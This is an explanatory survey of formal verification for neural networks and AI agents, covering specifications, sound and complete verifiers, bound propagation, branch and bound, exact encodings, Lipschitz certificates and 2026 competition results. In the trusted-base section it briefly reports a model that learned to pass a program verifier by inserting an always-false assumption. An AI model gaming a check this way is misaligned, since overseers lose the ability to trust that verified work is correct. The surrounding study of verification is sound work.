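# Formal verification of neural networks and AI agents: what can and cannot be certified

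## What a formal certificate says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case the property covers, not only in the cases someone tested. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, dates the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction and then combined these facts, and most proofs about programs still work this way.

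In the last decade, researchers have extended formal verification to neural networks, the learned programs behind image recognition and chatbots, and more recently to AI agents, which use such networks to act through other software. A specification states precisely what condition the output or action must meet for every input or situation in a given set. A certificate is a checked argument that a specification holds, together with the assumptions the argument rests on.

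### A network is a function

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and outputs numbers. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common nonlinear function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

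Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two networks small enough to write out. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which is exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has the same shape, but its weights look like something that came out of training:

0.24 · ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

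Given 3 and 2, it returns 3.049, and given 4 and 9, it returns 9.026. So it too seems to return roughly the larger number, though nobody could tell that from the weights.

A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each category and answers with the highest-scoring one. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, has ten outputs. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores are tied and the answer switches from one category to another. If each input is only two numbers, the boundary can be drawn as a line on paper, but with thousands of numbers it is a surface that nobody can draw or list. Most questions about a classifier's reliability are about how close the boundary is to the inputs people care about.

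### Testing and proof

Suppose someone wants to use Bollig's second network to approximate the maximum of two inputs and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The specification is that, for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. A tester tries all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10. Every pair passes, and the worst error is about 0.06.

The specification is still false, because the network returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. The failures fill a thin wedge where x₂ is less than roughly a twelfth of x₁. The wedge covers about 4 percent of the square, and none of the hundred test points lies inside it. The tests found no failures at those points but could not rule them out elsewhere in the square.

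A proof has to cover the whole set of inputs at once. If the specification is narrowed so that both inputs lie between 1 and 10, the second weighted sum never falls below −1 + 1.13 = 0.13 and the first is always positive, so those two ReLUs never output zero. Only the third can, depending on which input is larger. That leaves two cases, and in each the network is a plain weighted sum. Its error is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ when x₂ is larger and 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ when x₁ is larger. Over the whole range, both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.063. The narrower specification therefore holds for all of the infinitely many input pairs in the range, including fractions. Verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, automate this reasoning for networks with far too many ReLUs to work through by hand.

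In general a specification for a network f has the form

for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P

where X is the set of inputs and P the condition. A counterexample is a single x in X for which P fails, such as the pair (10, 0) above. To prove the specification is to show that no counterexample exists, and as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, verifiers work on the problem from that side: they look for an x that breaks P, and the property is proved when they can show that the hunt has no solution.

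Proving that no counterexample exists is different from searching for one and finding none. The two are easy to confuse because the searches are good. An adversarial attack, the usual tool, starts from an input and follows the network's gradients (the directions in which small changes move the scores most) towards a wrong answer. With only two inputs, even random guessing would soon have hit the wedge. But Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed how much a strong search can miss. They trained 26 networks with two conflicting aims, to give the wrong answer at certain chosen inputs and to withstand attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could still find. This left 206 counterexamples that the searches miss, and treating a failed search as a proof would have been wrong in each of those cases.

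The two possible answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Checking a claimed counterexample takes only one run of the network. The annual competition for verifiers relies on this. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that breaks the condition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An answer of "no counterexample exists" comes with no such input to run. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes this point about solvers, the general-purpose search programs that many proofs rely on. The remedy described there is for the solver to write out its reasons so that a much smaller program can check them line by line.

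Philipp's small example has four conditions on two true-or-false variables: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. The proof that they cannot all hold has two steps. The first two conditions together require x to be true. Given x, the third requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false. Checkers for this kind of proof do no searching, which keeps them small enough that people have proved such checkers correct.

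### Sound and complete

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. (Some definitions, such as the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), also require a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. That is a cheap extra, since running the network settles it.)

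A verifier can be sound without being complete, and the reverse is also possible. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but incomplete. A more useful verifier of this kind quickly computes an over-estimate of the network's possible outputs. If everything in the over-estimate satisfies P, so do the real outputs. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown". Complete verifiers split the problem into cases, as in the two-case argument above, and the number of cases can grow exponentially, so they may take too long to be practical.

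Soundness is the more important of the two qualities, and the competition's scoring reflects that. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one false proof cancels fifteen correct ones. One entrant in 2026, SobolBox, samples the network heavily, refines the most suspicious points, and returns "proved" if the range of outputs it has seen stays within the condition. In its own description, these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound". That seems right, because SobolBox tests the network very thoroughly, but a range built from samples can only underestimate the true range of outputs.

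### What people specify

Nobody can write a formula over pixels that defines when a picture shows a dog, so "answer 'dog' when the picture shows a dog" cannot serve as a formal specification for an image classifier. Bollig observes that if somebody could write such a formula, there would probably be no need for the network. Turing could compare the factorial routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but no such definition exists for most of what networks do.

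Researchers therefore fell back on a property that needs no definition of a dog. Local robustness is the property that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a perturbation ball, which means all inputs within a distance epsilon (ε) of some given input. Usually every pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Written out for an image x₀ whose correct category is y:

for all x with every pixel within ε of x₀, the score for y is higher than the score for any other category

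Local robustness means that the decision boundary does not enter the ball around the input. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that this became the standard property because it always makes sense for images and text, where a functional specification is often impractical or impossible.

One of the competition's image benchmarks uses small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each and sets ε to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. All the pictures in that ball look the same to a human eye. Each number can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, so the ball holds up to 3 to the power 3,072 distinct pictures, a figure with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of them, which testing could never do.

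A certificate of local robustness covers only one image and its immediate surroundings, so the next image needs its own. A slight rotation of the picture usually falls outside the certified ball because it changes many pixels by a lot. Albarghouthi lists rotation, contrast and white balance among the changes for which one would want further specifications. Local robustness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a network that answers "7" to every picture is locally robust everywhere.

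Other properties fit the same general form:

- An output range bounds the result. One benchmark network guesses where a record sits in a database, and its specification limits how far off the guess may be.
- Monotonicity requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output, as one would want from a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return.
- An if-then rule ties a region of inputs to a required response. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, one rule of this kind reads: if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and far slower, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. (In this network the lowest score wins.)

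Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Bollig's example is fairness in lending, where two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity must get the same decision. For such properties, x is a pair of inputs and P is a condition on both outputs.

### What the proof is about

None of this yet covers AI agents, which are language models (networks that produce text) connected to tools such as a calendar, a payment system or an email account. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model plans, may call a tool, and receives the tool's result for the next round. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to send a given email to a given address. The model only writes the request. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own", and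 in OpenAI's *function calling* guide the application's code likewise executes the call.

That division of labour makes a second kind of proof possible. Doshi and colleagues imagine an agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user books a sensitive medical appointment over a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers, mentioning the appointment by name. A second model that screens outgoing mail would catch many such messages but miss some. The paper instead proposes ordinary software that inspects every tool call before it runs and refuses those that break a rule. A proof about that software can cover every call the model might write, including foolish or malicious ones, without a theory of how the model produces them.

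A proof about an AI system can concern different objects, so a claim that the system is "verified" means little unless it specifies which one. A proof about the network's function shows that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. A proof about the surrounding software establishes what the whole system can do, whatever the model proposes.

The remaining kind of certificate is a statistical statement about the network. If 300 inputs drawn at random from some source all pass, then we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the inputs from that source would fail. This is also a theorem, but it allows a few failures and depends on future inputs coming from the same source. Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier called NNV that offers such a method alongside its exact ones because it copes better with large networks, though its guarantees are only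 probabilistic.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate to be reliable. A "2 kg" label on a parcel similarly depends on the scale being accurate, the clerk having read it correctly, and the parcel on the van being the one that was weighed. The label lists none of these conditions, but it can be wrong if any of them fails.

Philipp's project provides such a list. AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs, no human reviewed them, and verified checkers decided what to accept. The project still has to trust the small core program that checks the proofs, the compilers that turn checked code into something a machine can run, the parsers that read the input files, and the human judgement that each specification states what its author meant. Philipp has a practical reason for being so explicit. Researchers have already seen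 a model learn to pass a program verifier by inserting an assumption that is always false, from which any conclusion follows.

Even with checking, a person still has to get the specification right. Philipp's system locks a specification after review so that no agent can weaken it, but Philipp acknowledges that this can also lock in a wrong specification. If someone certifies Bollig's second network for inputs between 1 and 10 and then feeds it a zero, the certificate is still valid, but it doesn't cover that input and the answer may be bad.

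A proof also depends on whether the system it describes matches the one in use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists this condition alongside the property, the model, the assumptions and the abstractions. It matters for neural networks because most of the theory treats a network as a function on real numbers with unlimited precision, as the error calculation above did. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes this theoretical network from deployed versions, which run on actual hardware and round their numbers at almost every step.

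## How a verifier proves a property of a network

Leaving rounding aside, a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show nearly every technique that current verifiers use. (A neuron is one weighted sum together with the ReLU that follows it.) This network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂

Class B's score is y, and class A's score is always 2.5. The specification requires A to score higher than B at every point of the square, so y must stay below 2.5. The square is a perturbation ball with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, so this is a small example of local robustness.

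Most classifiers have more than two classes, but the problem has the same form. In the formulation given in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), the verifier adds a last layer that subtracts each rival class's score from the correct class's score and keeps the smallest difference. The network is robust if this difference stays above zero throughout the ball. In our example the difference is 2.5 − y, so the verifier can prove robustness by finding an upper bound on y that is below 2.5.

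The specification is true. The maximum of y is 2, which it reaches along the whole right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1.

### Intervals

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can have. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 4. Because 4 is more than 2.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

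The bound of 4 is sound because the interval at each step contains every value that can occur. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so no input makes both equal 2. The calculation doesn't account for this because it keeps only each neuron's lower and upper bounds, not the inputs that produce them.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. The difficulty is the bend in the ReLU. If a neuron's input z is never negative, then ReLU(z) is just z, and if z is never positive, then ReLU(z) is 0. Only a neuron whose input can have either sign causes trouble, and verification researchers call such a neuron unstable. Suppose its input ranges from l (negative) to u (positive). The graph of the ReLU between those two points lies on or below the straight line that joins its ends, so

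ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is a relaxation, meaning a simpler over-estimate that is cheap to compute. Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with interval bounds. On the square, x₁ + 2 is at most 3, which improves on the bound of 4 but still doesn't prove the property. At (1, 0), for example, each neuron outputs 1, but its line allows 1.5.

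Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this calculation into a general algorithm for networks of any depth, which they named CROWN. To find an upper bound on an output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron by a straight line in its own input. A neuron with a positive weight gets a line above its curve, and a neuron with a negative weight gets a line below it.
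3. Collect the terms. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer further back, so repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the resulting formula over the ball.

The maximum in step 4 can be calculated directly, without a search. If the formula is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c and each input may move by up to ε from the centre, the maximum is the formula's value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the a's. In the example, that is 2 + 1 × (1 + 0) = 3.

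Step 2 needs the numbers l and u for every neuron. CROWN gets them by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were the output, starting with the earliest layer. In the two-neuron network these ranges are exact. In a deep network, a loose range in an early layer gives a poor line and so loosens the ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output.

Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to certify networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. It also works for smooth nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, because the lines only have to stay above and below the curve. DeepPoly, another method from the same period, bounds each ReLU with the same kind of lines, and later papers often report the two as a single baseline.

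Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, and the best slope depends on the property to be proved. If the goal is to prove that y is never negative, using slope α for both neurons gives y ≥ 2αx₁, which is at least −2α. A slope of 0 therefore proves the claim, while a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, which is too weak. If the goal is to prove that h₁ − (x₁ + x₂) is never negative, a slope of 1 works and a slope of 0 gives −2. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues report that this increased the size of the certified ball by up to 26 percent.

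Current verifiers also tune the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop tuning at any time and at worst return a loose bound. Tuning the slopes doesn't improve the upper bound of 3, because both neurons have positive weights there and only the upper lines matter.

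### Branch and bound

A person working by hand would prove the property by cases, as with the three-neuron network that approximates a maximum. Depending on the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds 2 on the square.

Listing every sign combination takes up to 2ᵁ cases for a network with U unstable neurons, which is out of the question for all but tiny networks. Branch and bound tries to avoid most of them. It computes a cheap bound first, splits a case in two only when the bound fails, and then computes a new bound for each half. On the example it goes like this:

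| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | 2 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

Three finished cases cover the square, one fewer than the full list. The saving is trivial here, but in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons it can determine whether the verifier returns an answer or times out, though only if most branches close early.

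If A's score is lowered to 1.8, the specification is false, and the same tree leads to a counterexample. In the last row the network is exactly 2x₁, with no over-estimate left, so the value of 2 at the point (1, 0) is a real output. Running the network there gives 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds 1.8. In practice, many tools look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. NNV tests a fixed number of sample inputs and starts on the proof only if none of them breaks the property, according to its team's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

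The argument for completeness is the same as in the last row. When every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is a weighted sum on that piece, and the verifier can find its maximum exactly. But the verifier must then maximise only over inputs that satisfy the sign conditions, and plain CROWN can't do that. Suppose a neuron in a deeper layer had 2x₁ + x₂ as its input, in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The formula in step 4 maximises over the whole square and gives 3, at the corner (1, 1), even though that corner is outside the case.

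Wang and colleagues solved this with β-CROWN, which subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression for any β ≥ 0. Within the case, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the subtraction never lowers the expression, and an upper bound on the new expression is also an upper bound on the old one. With β = 1 the expression becomes x₁, and its maximum over the square is 1 instead of 3. Each split neuron gets its own β, and the verifier tunes all of them together with the slopes by gradient ascent. Again, every permitted value gives a valid bound.

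The multipliers also let the verifier detect empty cases, where the assumed signs contradict each other and no input satisfies them all. In such a case, increasing the β's lowers the upper bound without limit, so the verifier can drop it. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound with plain CROWN misses these contradictions and so isn't complete unless a slower solver checks for them.

That slower solver, the usual choice before 2021, uses linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best slopes and multipliers their bound equals the solver's, provided both start from the same ranges for the hidden neurons. β-CROWN computes this bound by gradient steps on a graphics processor, many cases at a time. On 100 robustness properties of one small image network, with a limit of one hour each, an older verifier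 that used the solver averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 percent. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3 percent. It was faster even though it checked about 208,000 cases per property, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier, because it processed each case much more quickly. Some of the gap is probably due to hardware, because the older verifier's figures come from its developers' own runs.

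Verification time also depends on which neuron the verifier splits. The same β-CROWN verifier took 226 seconds when it picked neurons by a quick estimate of the likely gain, and 118 seconds when it tested the few most promising splits and kept the best.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, save time by skipping bound calculations that are unlikely to settle a case. The table contains one such calculation: splitting on x₁ + x₂ left the bound at 3 in the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which settled nothing. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound nearly always improves with depth along a branch, so their tool can find where it crosses the threshold without checking every depth. The tool splits several neurons at once, doubles the number with each jump while the bound keeps failing, and then finds the crossing point by repeatedly halving the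 remaining range. Across 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent. The bound improved at every step on at least 97 percent of the branches in four of their five networks, but on only 72 percent in the fifth.

Branch and bound is useful even when it doesn't finish, because the worst bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole ball and is usually much better than the first bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. Wang and colleagues measured it for several networks. For one network that reads handwritten digits, CROWN alone certified 1 percent of the images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 70.5 percent in an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks had already shown that no verifier could certify more than 76.5 percent.

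A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the example square at x₁ = 0 gives a left half where x₁ + 2 is at most 2 and a right half where new bounding lines give at most 8/3. The bound of 8/3 is still too high, but one more cut at x₁ = 0.5 finishes the proof. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance network. It is infeasible for images with 3,072 input values, since halving the range of each value once would give 2^3,072 pieces.

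### Exact encodings

Instead of managing the cases itself, a verifier can hand them all to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch δ that is 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint and h ≥ z force h = z, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. If δ = 0, the third constraint and h ≥ 0 force h = 0, and h ≥ z then rules out positive z. So these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. In the example they become h₁ ≤ 2δ₁ and h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − δ₁), and h₂ has the same pair with δ₂ and x₁ − x₂ in place of δ₁ and x₁ + x₂. A solver that maximises h₁ + h₂ returns 2, which proves the property for a score of 2.5. For a score of 1.8, the point where the solver found the maximum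 is a counterexample.

Without the requirement that δ be a whole number, the encoding reduces to exactly the straight-line relaxation. The solver can then take x = (1, 0) and δ = 0.75 for both neurons, which permits h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, and the answer is 3 again.

Mixed-integer solvers are exact but slow, and their speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes them as fast on networks trained to be easy to verify and much slower on ordinary ones. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses a mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks, according to its team's description in Ladner and colleagues. For other networks, it relies on bound propagation and branch and bound.

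Reluplex, which Guy Katz and four colleagues published in 2017, is the best-known early exact verifier. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. It starts from a solution that may violate some of the ReLU relations and repairs them one at a time. Only when the repairs keep failing does it split a neuron into separate cases for positive and negative input. Katz and his colleagues also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Zhang and colleagues say Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

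### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

If exact methods are slow, an obvious hope is to find better lines for the fast ones. For a single ReLU, though, there is a best possible relaxation, and it isn't good enough for the example. It is the triangle between the curve and its upper line:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

At the input (1, 0), both neurons have z = 1, and the triangle allows each h to be as large as 1.5. Any method that describes each neuron only by its triangle must therefore allow y = 3, however good its optimisation is.

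Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly. Some of these verifiers compute bounds directly from the relaxed network, while others search for the best multipliers in the dual optimisation problem. For ReLUs and most other common nonlinear functions, the best bound from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem is the same as the best bound from the relaxed problem.

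To find out whether this limit mattered in practice or the fast methods were still far from it, Salman and colleagues computed it by solving linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One of their test networks read handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and was trained on adversarial examples. With ε = 0.1, the network's answer was already wrong or was changed by an attack on 16 percent of test images, so its true error rate under attack is at least 16 percent. A fast relaxed verifier could prove only that this rate was at most 71 percent, and the best possible triangle bound was 62 percent. A mixed-integer solver given an hour per image lowered the bound to 34 percent, so on more than a quarter of all the test images the network was provably robust but no triangle method could show it.

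The size of the gap depends on the network. For one whose training had already used a relaxed verifier, the exact error rate at the same ε was 14.5 percent and the best triangle bound was 17.2. In that case the limit costs little. (Networks like this tend to pay in accuracy, because the training gives up some correct answers to get provable ones.)

A verifier can get past this limit while still relaxing each neuron separately. The triangle relaxation treats a neuron's input z as a single number between l and u. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes the neuron as a function of all the separate numbers that go into z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂ everywhere on the square. Similarly, h₂ is at most 1 − x₂. These bounds add up to 2, the exact maximum, which proves the property without any splits. However, a neuron with many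 inputs has a very large number of such inequalities, so a verifier has to find the few that help.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Another way to tighten a relaxation is to add constraints that link several neurons. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every input to the network but rules out some of the relaxation's impossible points. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is a cutting plane. It holds in each of the four sign cases, and it removes the point where x = (1, 0) and both neurons output 1.5. Adding it lowers the bound from 3 to 2.

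Finding good cuts is harder than using them. Zhou and colleagues compare their work with two methods that feed cuts into bound propagation: GCP-CROWN, which can take them from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS, which derives them from conflicts found during branch and bound. The table above shows how BICCOS can work. The case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 closed at once, so any counterexample must have δ₁ = 1. The network is symmetric, so the case x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 would close in the same way, and any counterexample must also have δ₂ = 1. These constraints, each learned in one branch, reduce the work in the others by leaving only one of the four sign combinations to check, where y = 2x₁.

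The method in *Clip-and-Verify* gets its extra constraints almost for free, from bounds that the verifier has already computed. The first linear bound on the example was y ≤ x₁ + 2. It failed on the whole square, but it does prove the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only the strip with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 is still open. On that strip both ReLU inputs range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and the sum is

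y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8

which is at most 2.4. That is below 2.5, so the property is proved with no sign splits at all. Cutting the inputs in half took two rounds to reach the same strip.

The method Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping shrinks a region of inputs to the smallest box that contains every input for which the property is still unproven, using a simple formula to find the new edges. The verifier then reuses its existing formulas to update the bounds on the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For one mid-sized network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to recompute the bounds from scratch.

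A box can fit the open region poorly. In the earlier case of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 with a deeper neuron whose input is 2x₁ + x₂, the open region is half the square, cut along a diagonal. The smallest box around it is the whole square, so relaxed clipping leaves the bound at 3. Complete clipping applies the constraint to each neuron's bound directly, using a multiplier as β-CROWN does. The bound as a function of the multiplier is |2 − β| + |1 − β|, which is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2. Its lowest value must be at one of those corners or at β = 0, so the verifier checks only those points and finds the exact answer, 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues found complete clipping about 880 times faster than a commercial linear-programming solver, at similar accuracy, even when they stopped the solver after ten steps.

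Either kind of clipping can also show that a case is empty. If the box's new lower edge lies above its new upper edge, no input satisfies the constraints, and the verifier discards the case without computing another bound.

Complete clipping can greatly reduce the number of cases, but it adds work to each one, so the running time can fall by less or even rise. On one benchmark with few inputs, it cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell only from 115 seconds to 84. On a benchmark of networks that stand in for database components, it halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, while relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping.

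One of the harder tests in the same paper involves a learned controller for a simplified drone. The verifier must prove that an energy-like quantity keeps falling over a large range of positions and speeds, which shows that the drone settles down. Without clipping, the verifier failed to finish in three days. With complete clipping, it needed about 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. Over a larger range, relaxed clipping also ran out of time, and complete clipping took about 29 hours and 1.5 billion cases. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team lists clipping as that year's addition to its tool and says it more than halved the problem size and running time on tasks of this type.

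Clipping has a smaller effect on image networks, where it works best together with cuts. On one benchmark, where at most 168 properties could be proved, β-CROWN proved 119, BICCOS 121, and BICCOS with clipping 131.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

All the methods so far take a fixed ball and try to prove that the answer is constant inside it. A Lipschitz certificate instead computes a ball where the answer is constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d.

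Let m(x) be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant L and is positive at some input x₀. At distance d from x₀ the margin is at least m(x₀) − L·d, and this is positive as long as

d < m(x₀)/L

If the margin m has Lipschitz constant L, the classifier gives the same answer at every input closer to x₀ than m(x₀)/L, the certified radius. If we know only that each score has Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is m(x₀)/(2L), because two scores could move in opposite directions and the margin can then change twice as fast.

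In the example, y is 0 at the centre (0, 0), so the margin there is 2.5. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single input, y changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, which can be checked in each of the four sign cases. The certified radius is therefore 2.5/2 = 1.25. The whole square lies within distance 1 of the centre, so this proves the specification with one run of the network and one division.

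The work here was in finding L, which required checking the four sign cases again. For a larger network, the usual shortcut is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the results, since a ReLU never magnifies a change. The first layer of the example can double a change, because both inputs may move by d and x₁ + x₂ then moves by 2d. Adding h₁ and h₂ can double it again. That gives L = 4 and a radius of 0.625, which is too small to cover the square. The implied bound on y is 4, the same as from intervals. The errors multiply with depth, so if each of ten layers overstates the magnification by 50%, the final constant is nearly 58 times too large and the radius is 58 times too small. Zhang and colleagues note that bounds of this type can also be very loose because they make no use of the special shape of the ReLU.

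The choice of distance also matters. With straight-line distance, each layer of the example magnifies distances by at most √2. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives 2 for the whole network, which happens to be exact. The certified region is a disc of radius 1.25 around the centre. The corners of the square are 1.41 from the centre, so the certificate doesn't cover them even though the bound is exact.

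Even an exact Lipschitz constant can certify a smaller distance than the true one, because it assumes the output changes at its steepest rate everywhere. At the point (−0.5, 0), y is also 0 and the formula again gives 1.25 (with distance measured per input), but the nearest tie between the classes is 1.5 away, because y stays flat near that point before it begins to climb. A local constant, valid only within some distance R of the input, can certify a larger distance, but not one beyond R.

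A global Lipschitz constant has to be computed only once. Each new input then needs one run of the network, with no search or case analysis, which is why some researchers train networks to have a small constant from the start. The constant must be a proven upper bound, however. CLEVER, a method that estimates the local constant statistically, scales to large networks and gives a fair idea of how robust they are. But its estimate can be too low, which would make the resulting radius too large, so Zhang and colleagues do not count its score as a certificate.

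## What verifiers can prove today, and about which networks

The developers of these verifiers compare them once a year on a common set of problems. In the 2026 competition, run by Ladner and colleagues, each problem, or instance, consisted of one network, one specification and one time limit. Whoever proposed a set of instances also chose the time limits, which in the main track ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a very large image network. Every tool ran on a rented machine of the same cost, and ten of the thirteen used one with a single graphics processor.

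The main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94 percent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong verdicts. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines known techniques, including linear bounds with tuned slopes, mixed-integer programs, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT came third with 2,679, and Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378.

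Konstantin Kaulen entered a minimal tool called SuperSimple to show how far basic methods get. It runs an attack, computes CROWN bounds and then tunes the slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It solved 1,551 instances, nearly half. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the additional techniques in the best tools help almost entirely with proofs.

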